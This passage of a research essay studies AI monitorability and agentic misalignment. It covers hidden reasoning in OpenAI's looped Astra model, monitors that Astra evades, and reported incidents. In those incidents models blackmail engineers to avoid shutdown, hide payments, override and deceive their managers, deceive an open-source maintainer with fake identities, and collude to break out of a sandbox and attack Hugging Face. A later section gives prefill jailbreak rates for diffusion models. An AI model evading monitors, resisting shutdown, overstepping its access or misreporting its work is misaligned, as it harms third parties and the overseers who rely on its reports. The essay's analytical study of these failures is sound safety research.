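After the first report, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that Astra's architecture "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He recognised from the article that the amount of hidden reasoning seemed limited. He was most worried about the natural next step, scaling up the hidden part until the model reasons almost entirely without words. After Pachocki's reply, Greenblatt welcomed the figure but said it was consistent with a configurable "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. He asked whether a little extra training would let Astra make good use of many more loops, whether it was already unusually good at unwritten reasoning, and whether the design made it natural to add much more depth next time. He wrote that the development would be a lot less concerning if there were only a few loops and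 adding more did not help much.

Raschka calls looping "just a tiny architectural tweak". It adds computation before each token, as any extra layer does, and does not stop a model from writing out its reasoning. If Astra writes less because it computes more internally, a larger ordinary model would also write less. Raschka compares two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and the larger GPT-5.6 Sol. Luna uses about 80 per cent more tokens than Sol for similar performance, and he doubts that this makes Sol much less interpretable.

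Raschka seems right about two models of equal depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* agrees, and guesses that a 32-layer model run twice is slightly easier to monitor than a 64-layer model, because sharing the weights restricts what the second pass can do. A commenter there who worked on Geiping's model found that the model's state after each loop could be decoded into something meaningful, which would give a monitor extra evidence.

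Greenblatt worries about what happens later, and in that respect looping does differ from adding layers. To deepen an ordinary model, a developer has to train a new one, and the extra layers make training slower and more expensive. A developer could do nearly all of a looped model's training at a low loop count, then run the finished model at a higher one. Geiping and colleagues made this possible by randomly varying the number of loops during training.

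Not every looped model has an adjustable loop count. Nanbeige's developers fixed theirs at two after finding that more loops brought small gains and made training slower and less stable. Geiping's model stopped improving on a common-sense test after about eight loops but kept improving on mathematics and programming. If OpenAI's design behaves the same way, more loops would help most on tasks that require reasoning, which are also the tasks where people most want to see the reasoning. To answer Greenblatt, OpenAI would have to disclose the range of loop counts it used in training and how Astra performs above its normal loop count.

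Several of the experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Thomas Larsen had called the first report very bad if true. He then described Pachocki's clarification as "great news", but still urged companies to go no further in this direction. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but thought a gradual slide towards many loops would be very bad.

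### How much hidden depth is too much

One proposed limit is very generous. Fabien Roger has suggested counting a model as relying mainly on text if no more than 100,000 serial operations can happen without the information passing through words that some people can understand. Roger estimates that one pass through GPT-3 takes about 400, so a model of that depth could make 250 passes before reaching the limit. If GPT-4's depth was anywhere near GPT-3's, a model with twice that depth would use less than 1 per cent of the allowance. (Roger's count is coarser than Redwood's, which breaks each sum into additions of two numbers, so the 5,504 steps above do not belong on the same scale.)

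Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks limits of this kind provide almost no protection. He asked experts on circuit complexity, the study of what networks of simple operations can compute, and reports that they agree a bound on depth achieves little unless it is very low. He called a bound in the hundreds a "fake bound". A wide network can do an enormous amount of work in a few hundred steps as long as the work divides into parallel parts. For example, a computer that adds numbers in pairs, doing all the additions in a round at once, can sum 1,024 numbers in ten rounds and more than a million in twenty.

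Irving's argument concerns what a network could compute in principle, and a trained model may fall far short of that. Measurements of what models do without writing are therefore more informative. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites experiments on open models in which multiplying the number of layers by 1.3 doubled the length of task a model could do with no written reasoning. Task length here means how long the task takes a person. Doubling the layers amounts to about 2.6 such steps (1.3^2.6 ≈ 2), so the task length would double about 2.6 times, making it about six times as long.

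According to the post, whose author worked on those experiments, they had several confounders and the team is not very confident in the exact figure. Running the same layers again probably helps less than adding new ones. If a second pass were worth only as much as 30 per cent more layers, the task length would double instead of growing sixfold. The formula also can't hold indefinitely. It implies that ten times the layers would make the tasks more than 400 times as long, and nobody has tested that. But even a much weaker relationship would make Roger's limit of 250 passes far too loose.

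A model that can do longer tasks without writing out its reasoning is not necessarily able to defeat oversight either. Joey Yudelson roughly estimated that doubling a model's ability to get past monitors on one standard test would take six to eight times as many layers. On that estimate, doubling the layers would improve this ability by only 25 to 30 per cent.

"Within a factor of two" is reassuring compared with Roger's limit, but less so given how slowly depth has been growing. Redwood Research finds that open models have become only slightly deeper in recent years, and that none of those that reason in written words exceeds 17,000 steps by its count. A doubling through looping would equal years of ordinary growth. Redwood recommends that companies disclose their models' step counts, which they can calculate from the design before training begins. The count doesn't show whether later training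 has made the written reasoning misleading, so Redwood wants companies to publish direct tests of monitorability alongside it.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI did publish direct tests. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. The system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, gives figures for this control. When the models' chains of thought were between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about how to reason in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

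OpenAI compared a monitor that read only the model's reasoning with one that saw only its actions and outputs and one that saw everything. The reasoning-only monitor caught a smaller share of misbehaviour with Astra than with earlier models, although on some tests it did almost as well as before. The monitor that saw only actions and outputs caught a larger share than before. These scores measure recall, so they leave out false alarms. An earlier OpenAI measure, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, accounted for both recall and false alarms.

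Most of the worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection. Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably tell if the model was covertly underperforming on an evaluation. This also affects tests for dangerous abilities. A developer who concludes from a low score that a model lacks such an ability assumes that the model was trying, and reading its written reasoning had been one way to check.

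The argument from necessity held up better. When OpenAI gave Astra an extra mathematics problem to solve covertly, and the problem was hard enough to need written working, the monitor that saw everything always noticed. OpenAI infers that the risk may be largely confined to misbehaviour that a model can carry out without writing. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a harmful project may require notes but not incriminating ones, just as a person planning a revolution could make good use of a notebook of train times. Both points seem sound. Astra still finds it hard to hide long misaligned reasoning, but a task that needs written reasoning will not necessarily produce writing that reveals its purpose.

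The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra could do mathematics tasks about 30 minutes long without writing anything. *Astra is hard to monitor* estimates that Astra's general abilities would predict 5 to 9 minutes. The measured figure is three to six times that, about what a doubling of layers could produce under the 1.3 rule. This is suggestive at best. The institute warned that it had little time for testing and that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result. The expected range is one writer's estimate, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how Astra's depth compares with Sol's.

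### Why monitorability fell

OpenAI attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence. Tomek Korbak, then at the company, wrote that neither the architecture nor direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. Korbak had found that, across a few generations of models, control over the chain of thought correlated strongly with the ability to work without one. This control had also increased during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models.

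In March, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning reduced this control. Six months later, the finding no longer held for Astra, the company's newest model. Astra was still a transformer that reasoned in text and learned from checked results, so someone looking for a new paradigm would have had no reason to doubt the March finding.

*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that greater capability can't be the whole explanation, because the drop is too large for the existing trend and nobody seems to have predicted it. OpenAI might also have put pressure on the reasoning by accident, as Anthropic once did. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki himself points to more than intelligence. He says that models now mix reasoning with tool use and communication with people and other AIs, and that developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which blurs the line between what is graded in training and what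 is left alone. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear and says that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

The most direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether they use looping, and compare them. Outsiders can't run even a rough version, because OpenAI does not offer the public a setting that turns off Astra's reasoning. In the system card, OpenAI says it will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that alignment generalises, but it does not specify the limit.

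OpenAI gave a fuller answer in November, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* Pachocki and colleagues (2026) examined pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training data written by other models. They used two proxies for monitorability: how much a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control the chain of thought it writes. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and model-written data could increase models' control over what they write in one. The researchers call both proxies imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

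The study partly supports Pachocki's September claim that the decline did not depend on architecture, since it identifies other causes. But it also finds that architecture can contribute, as the critics had argued. This does not mean that looping caused most of Astra's drop. The finding about model-written data is another reason to ask which models wrote a new model's training text.

### When an ordinary improvement reduces legibility

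According to Pachocki and colleagues, lowering a model's perplexity in pretraining also makes it better at reasoning without writing. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss per token. A loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, meaning that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.9 gives about 6.7. Lowering perplexity is the purpose of pretraining, and developers have worked on it for as long as there have been language models, so this finding is the study's most awkward for the distinction between engineering novelty and safety-relevant novelty.

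*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), posted on December 5, collects further evidence that the two are strongly correlated. The correlation could arise because better models are better at most things, but there is also a plausible mechanism. Writers leave out steps, and imitation training rewards a model for doing those steps silently. If a textbook prints "17 × 23 = 391" with no working, a model can assign a high probability to "391" only by doing the multiplication before it writes the next token.

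A developer could therefore keep the architecture, the rewards and the model's job the same, pretrain the next model better, and end up with a chain of thought that reveals less. This involves no new idea, but it meets the definition of safety-relevant novelty because it alters legibility. It also weakens Raschka's reassurance that looping is like making a model larger, which he expected readers to find harmless. Making a model larger usually lowers its perplexity, so it reduces legibility in a similar way.

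The result also complicates the case that imitation is the safer kind of training. It doesn't affect Cohen and Hutter's argument that an imitator has no reason to seize power, since that argument concerns what training rewards. But a model whose motives come mostly from human text could become harder to read as it got better at predicting that text. Pachocki's proposed limit on pretraining loss would slow the growth of unwritten reasoning from this source, although draganover notes that architectural improvements can also add to it.

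If every improvement in pretraining counts as safety-relevant, a yes-or-no test would flag nearly every new model without helping anyone decide which evidence to recheck, so evaluators need to know the size of the change. draganover asks all frontier laboratories to publish, as OpenAI has, how their models' perplexity relates to the length of task those models can do without a chain of thought. An evaluator could then compare that length with the length of the harmful tasks a monitor is supposed to catch. If the shortest dangerous task took an hour of reasoning, going from two minutes to three would make little difference. A model that could already do 50 minutes of reasoning without a chain of thought would need a different kind of monitor before its next upgrade, however routine the upgrade was.

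### Monitoring reasoning without words

A different kind of monitor might read the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested how much monitoring is still possible when a model reasons without words. They compared small models that write their reasoning with "latent" models, which feed an internal vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. The latent models are closer to the last row of the table above than to Astra, although they take only a few such steps.

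The researchers tested whether a monitor could tell when a model had relied on a hint. The hint was a sentence, added to each question, in which the user suggested the correct answer. A model counted as relying on the hint if it gave that answer only when the hint was there. The monitor saw only the version with the hint. Not all the models relied on hints readily, so the researchers trained them to. After this training, one latent model got 54 per cent of school mathematics problems right without a hint and 94 per cent with one.

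Written reasoning helped monitors on mathematics questions. When a model that reasoned in words had relied on the hint, its answer contradicted the last step of its calculation 79 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent otherwise. Written reasoning gave monitors no advantage on common-sense questions, because a model can usually write a plausible justification for whatever answer it was given. The best monitor in most cases was a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations as it produced the answer, and it worked for latent models as well as for models that reasoned in words. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model reasoned in words.

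The probes were less dependable on new material. The researchers scored each monitor by how often it would rank a case of hint-reliance above a case without it, where guessing gives 0.5. When they moved from one set of mathematics problems to another, the scores barely changed. On a different set of common-sense questions, the probe's average score fell from about 0.91 to 0.74 for one latent model, and from about 0.78 to 0.53 for the other, which is little better than guessing. For the model that reasoned in words, it fell only from about 0.81 to 0.76.

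All the models in the study derive from a single base model with a billion parameters, and none uses looped layers. Ferreira and colleagues also did not test whether reinforcement learning would hide the signal from their probes. Their result is still a good reason not to assume that losing the written reasoning means losing all oversight. However, a developer replacing a chain-of-thought monitor with a probe would have to train the probe on known examples of the misbehaviour and check it again on each new kind of task, whereas a person can read "Let's hack" in a transcript without such training.

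## From chat assistants to agents that act for hours

Alignment evidence about a model can become unreliable when a developer gives the model a different job, even if its architecture stays the same and its reasoning stays perfectly readable. A scaffold turns a chat model into an agent by running it in a loop, carrying out each command and returning the result until the model signals that it has finished. The basic loop takes very little code. Running it for hours takes more computing and a model that can keep track of its work, but no new idea about intelligence.

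The agent loop lets a model act directly. A chat model's harmful answer usually causes harm only if a person acts on it, whereas an agent can delete the files or send the message itself. The loop also changes which situations the model encounters. Over several hours, an agent may come across a broken tool, an exposed password, an instruction from another agent or a task with no solution, and its alignment training may have included none of these.

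### Why good conversations are weak evidence about agents

In a typical chat test, a user asks for something harmful and the model passes if it refuses. An agent more often receives a harmless request and comes across a harmful option partway through. It then has to recognise that the option is out of bounds and leave it alone, even though taking it would help with the task.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated case in which GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a founder who was closing a startup. The model sent 11 investors a notice with a payout figure that the company's lawyer had not approved. It then read files that recorded a $35,000 payment to the founder, left the payment out of a draft reply to an investor who had questioned the figure, and deleted the record when the founder called it outdated. It refused only when the founder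 asked it to rewrite the board minutes. In another run of the same scenario, it identified the problem and refused to send the notice. Each request in the first run looked more innocent than the whole sequence.

Small risks also add up over many steps. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 0.1 per cent of its steps. The chance that it breaks at least one rule in a task of *n* steps is

P(at least one violation) = 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

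The chance of at least one violation is 26 per cent for 300 steps and 63 per cent for 1,000. The formula assumes independence: the chance of a violation is the same at every step, regardless of what happened earlier. On the same assumption, even a chat record with no violations gives little reassurance. A developer who sees no violations in 1,000 separate one-step tests can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a 300-step task would include at least one violation 59 per cent of the time.

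Real violations are not independent, and this can make the estimate too high or too low. A model that breaks one rule may break several more in the same run, so fewer runs contain a violation than the formula predicts. But the risk may also rise as the model runs out of legitimate things to try, in which case short tests will underestimate it. Persistence helps with long tasks, and users usually want an agent to try another approach when a tool fails, but the same habit can lead it to bypass a barrier that someone put there on purpose.

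### Why chat training did not prevent blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic tested models from many developers as agents in fictional scenarios that gave them a reason to do something seriously wrong. The best-known scenario let a model blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96 per cent of the time, the highest rate among earlier models.

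Anthropic now thinks this behaviour came largely from pretraining and that later training failed to discourage it. It had also considered whether faulty rewards taught the models to behave this way. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training was ordinary chat RLHF with no tool use. That had been enough for models used mostly for conversation, but it didn't cover an agent with access to a company's email.

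Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest in the longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what pretraining taught it about AIs in stories. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude, so some of its good behaviour may have been tied to the character that safety training had shaped. But it still behaved badly quite often when the AI was called Claude.

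They then tried several kinds of extra training on Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three tests involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar scenarios in which the model resists temptation | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that also discuss the model's values | about 3% |
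| About 85 million tokens of the improved responses | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The last row is surprising because in those examples the model only advises a user who faces a dilemma, and has no tools or chance to act. This small dataset also produced the best overall result on a broader automated audit, while training on scenarios like the test had not improved the audit result. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the misalignment rate was 19 per cent.

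These results also complicate Leike's observation that agentic misalignment fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5, along with Haiku 4.5, on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations very different from those training scenarios it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The perfect scores of later models are better evidence, because Anthropic did not train them on those scenarios.

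A good score on one test of agents may not carry over to another. Lynch and colleagues put models in charge of a simulated research project at an AI company, where the model had objected to an experiment and its managers had overruled it. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, though it told the team each time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 of 20 and hid what it had done in 11. These results show that models from a family with a perfect score on the blackmail test could still override the people they worked for. The figures don't estimate how often this happens in real work, because the researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and 20 runs are too few to rank the models.

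### The UK institute's test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found agents attacking real targets during a cybersecurity test. The agents' task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. They worked in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the institute's other systems, but the institute had given them internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity in released products.

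AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

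Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the 17 Mythos 5 actions occurred in 9 of that model's 43 runs. If the actions had been spread at random, about 14 runs would have contained at least one. They were more clustered than the independence assumption predicts, and AISI traces most of them to one agent's sustained effort. An average rate per step would have described that agent's behavior poorly once it had begun that effort.

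The task was hard, and mistakes in some prompts led agents to believe that they could not solve it by permitted means, but some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI had also relied on two assumptions from earlier models that nobody had tested on a model this persistent. It had judged internet access an acceptable risk and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable. It also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told.

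*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but gave invalid justifications. The investigation found similar results in other companies' models. A questionnaire about whether the attack was acceptable would have made Mythos 5 look considerably safer than it was.

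Anthropic found a related problem when it investigated four other incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. In these tests, Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation.

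Anthropic then showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the rest of the task. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. The model could judge the evidence fairly well when nothing depended on the answer, but did so badly when admitting the system was real would have meant stopping work. I think this is the clearest sign in any of these investigations that a model's answer to an isolated question isn't reliable evidence of how it will act hours into a task.

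When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the system was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but did not behave much differently. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not indicated misalignment this severe. None of them included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

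### OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

A much larger incident happened the same month, during OpenAI's run of ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The test ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. The agents found a way to leave messages for each other through a shared service for installing software, then used previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet. Some then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

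METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack. Most were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the same investigation, attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts are approximate because the investigators had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they describe those agents as often unreliable.

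METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. They already knew how to produce the answers ExploitGym asked for, but believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained those answers legitimately. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

Impossible tasks seem to have been a large part of the cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task from the unsolved group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one from the rest:

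(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI's technical report adds that agents could become more likely to join in as they used more reasoning. A short test on solvable problems would not have included either condition.

Some agents recognised that they were doing something wrong. One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and continued. An evaluator who stopped reading at the objection would have judged that agent well behaved. Other agents refused and left, which suggests that their alignment training still had some effect, but enough stayed to continue the attack.

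OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that it had tried to probe beyond its permitted environment more often as reinforcement learning went on. Some training tasks were impossible as set. In one, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights and changed the time, and OpenAI's grader rewarded it. When no honest attempt can pass, outcome rewards can reinforce only cheating. Giving a model tools had therefore changed what its training rewarded as well as what it could do.

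OpenAI also trains agents to work together through an official channel, and thinks they generalised this habit to channels it had not approved. In rare cases during training, agents found each other's notes in shared systems and began to cooperate. Reinforcement learning then strengthened this behaviour. The more serious forms, such as passing data to agents working on other tasks, became much more common during one training run. An evaluation of a single agent could not have revealed this.

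The same models may behave quite differently in OpenAI's products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the instructions and surrounding software from its products. An alarming result from a test without them may therefore not carry over to a product. An evaluator needs to know which model, instructions, tools and time limit a test used.

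### A method can transfer when its results do not

A training method can work again in a new setting even when its results from the old one no longer hold. Anthropic could not predict from its chat results how Claude 4 would behave as an agent. It still trained models on examples of good answers and rewarded good behaviour through reinforcement learning, and these methods worked much better after it changed the data.

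One part of the old method, RLHF's model of people's preferences, worked poorly when Kutasov and colleagues used it to choose good examples for their new training. It did even worse than the filter that had reduced misalignment only from 22 to 15 per cent. They think it was poor at recognising good behaviour in these situations. A developer who reuses a training method therefore also has to check its graders, since an old grader can select bad examples for a new dataset.

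Training on advice to users improved agentic behaviour, even though this data did not show an agent at work. Anthropic also added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to chat tasks about harmful requests, leaving the user's request unchanged. Although the model never needed the tools, its scores on the agentic tests improved faster than with the original tasks alone. At least for the failures in these tests, varying the training data and teaching the reasons for good conduct may matter more than imitating the eventual job.

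Later models also behaved better as agents. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had tested models in a deliberately weakened sandbox to see whether they would use credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. The improvement was smaller in Anthropic's earlier recreation of its Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

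It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from training. Anthropic found that adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning reduced the biased reasoning behind the Mythos 5 incident, which is direct evidence that training helped. But in the recreation, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly saying that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. If they behaved better because they recognised a test, they would not necessarily behave better in real work.

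OpenAI reported progress on more ordinary tasks. It simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely to take unauthorised or destructive actions in realistic tests of web browsing and office computer work, though its safety overview gives no scores. The coding tasks resemble real work more closely than a scenario built to tempt a model. But a drop in flags can also mean that a monitor is missing more misbehaviour, which is a concern here because Astra's reasoning reveals less. Independent checks of what the agents did would make the comparison more convincing.

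Monitoring agents has had mixed results. OpenAI had not run its chain-of-thought monitors on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack, but it estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke in. Anthropic's new offline monitors, which also read a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they, too, accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught these behaviours reliably in tests.

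AISI no longer wants safety to depend on alignment training keeping an agent within its task. AISI (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. OpenAI is training models to stop safely when a task is impossible, to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, and to keep to their original permissions over long tasks. These are new uses of existing methods, and success on one kind of obstacle would not show that a model will handle another kind.

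Anthropic has some evidence that improvements of this kind can last through further training. It gave several copies of a small Claude model different alignment training, then trained them all with reinforcement learning. The copies that started out better aligned stayed ahead throughout. But Anthropic chose tasks that targeted harmlessness, so the experiment did not test whether the improvement would survive training in which agents face impossible tasks and earn rewards by breaking out of bounds. OpenAI found training of that kind in its own records.

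## A new architecture compared with a model that keeps learning

A developer could replace the transformer with a different kind of network while keeping the same rewards and the same job, or keep the transformer and let the model continue learning from its work after release. Someone who judges by engineering novelty would worry more about the new network. But if what matters is incentives, agency and legibility, continual learning should make old alignment evidence less reliable than the new network would. Researchers have run a fair number of experiments on new architectures, mostly with small models, while the case about continual learning rests more on argument.

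### State-space models

A transformer looks back at every earlier token each time it processes a new one, so its cost grows with the square of the text's length. A state-space model such as Mamba instead compresses what it has read into a memory of fixed size, called the state, and updates the state with each token. In some recent recurrent designs the state is a grid of numbers. Gated DeltaNet, for example, updates its grid S by the rule

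new S = α(I − βkkᵀ) × old S + βkvᵀ

The last term stores a list of numbers v, the content, under another list k, its label. The number β sets how strongly the content is stored, α makes older content fade, and the bracket erases part of what the grid already held under that label. Suppose the grid starts empty, β is 1, k is (1, 0) and v is (3, 5). The top row of the grid becomes (3, 5) and the bottom row stays at zero. At a later token, looking up the label (1, 0) returns (3, 5), and looking up (0, 1) returns (0, 0).

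Mamba has a hidden memory that persists across the whole text, but it still has to write out long reasoning because of a restriction on how that memory changes. As Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) explain in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Mamba and a similar design called RWKV use an associative update, which gives the same result however a computer groups the steps. This lets training process many tokens at once. It also lets a computer combine the updates in pairs, so 131,072 of them take only 17 rounds. The hidden serial depth of each layer therefore grows about as slowly with the length of the text as a transformer's does.

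Paulo and colleagues tried three tools built for transformers on these models, and most of what they tried worked. Steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations to make a behaviour more or less likely, changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in a transformer of similar size trained on the same data. It hardly affected sycophancy in either. The tuned lens, which reads a network's prediction partway through its layers, worked on both designs, as did probes for hidden knowledge. To test the probes, they trained models to answer wrongly whenever a question mentioned "Bob". A probe trained only on questions that mentioned "Alice" could still find the right answers to the "Bob" questions inside the network. They could also steer a model by changing its state, which a transformer does not have. One change to RWKV's state, derived from the instructions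 "Use French" and "Write in English", made it tell a story about dogs in French.

Most of these tools act on the vectors that pass from layer to layer, which both designs have. The grid-shaped memory caused more trouble for sparse autoencoders, a standard interpretability tool. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, ideally with each feature standing for one recognisable thing. Its features are vectors, but each token changes the grid by a matrix, which a vector can't replace. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) introduces a version whose features have the same form as kvᵀ. Each feature takes 256 numbers, compared with 16,384 for an unrestricted grid of the same size.

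To test the new features, Young replaced the model's own update at one token with a feature and measured how much the model's predictions changed. At 92.4 per cent of the positions tested in a small Qwen model, and 88.1 per cent in Mamba-2, the feature changed the predictions less than deleting the update did. Deletion is an easy comparison to beat, though. In one of the three layers tested, the median KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.40 with the feature and 1.09 with deletion, so the feature prevented a little under two-thirds of the change caused by deletion. On a Qwen model five times as large, the same method did no better than chance.

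A fixed-size memory may also make a model more likely to combine unrelated concepts in one feature. Nagaraj, Oruganti and Joshi (2026) compared a small Mamba model with a small transformer in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*. The transformer had separate features for different formatting oddities, whereas Mamba combined unrelated ones in shared "junk drawer" features. If this also happens with safety-relevant features in large models, an alarm based on one of them would go off for several unrelated reasons. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) notes that researchers have found circuits shared by Mamba and transformers, but that interpretability has so far led to few practical improvements in state-space models.

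### Language models that write by diffusion

A diffusion language model starts with an answer that is all blanks. At each step it predicts a token for every blank, keeps some of the predictions and leaves the rest blank, so it may well settle the last word before the first. In training, the developer hides a random share of the tokens in a text and the network learns to restore them, so it still learns by imitating human writing. LLaDA and Dream, two widely studied diffusion models, are themselves transformers. Diffusion therefore changes the training task and how the model generates text more than it changes the network, so it is a less clean example of a new architecture than Mamba.

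Between steps, a model of this kind passes on only the tokens it has fixed so far, so long reasoning still has to go through text. But the model could fix its conclusion before filling in the argument that appears above it, and the finished text could then give a misleading impression of how it reached the answer. Anyone monitoring the model's reasoning would therefore need a record of when it fixed each token.

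Safety training also behaves differently. Earlier work on ordinary models had found that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of the answer, which the model writes first. A diffusion model can write its first words anywhere in the answer. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave LLaDA and Dream harmful requests and fixed a phrase of agreement somewhere in the answer before the model began. They counted how often the finished answer was unsafe.

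| Position of the phrase | Unsafe answers, LLaDA | Unsafe answers, Dream |
|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Start of the answer | 93.9% | 74.1% |
| One-eighth of the way through | 71.9% | 31.6% |
| A quarter of the way | 51.1% | 20.5% |
| Halfway | 38.3% | 5.1% |
| Three-quarters of the way | 29.7% | 5.1% |

Even with the phrase three-quarters of the way through, LLaDA gave unsafe answers about 23 times as often as it did without it. An ordinary model has no equivalent weakness, because it has already written most of its answer by that point. LLaDA had also recognised the harmful requests that it answered. In 98 per cent of its unsafe answers, signs of a refusal appeared among its predictions along the way, but it fixed them in place only 4 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues reduced the number of unsafe answers without retraining the model, by making it keep refusal words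 that persisted through the early steps. *A2D* (2025), which developed safety training for models that write in any order, had called the safety of diffusion models largely unexplored.

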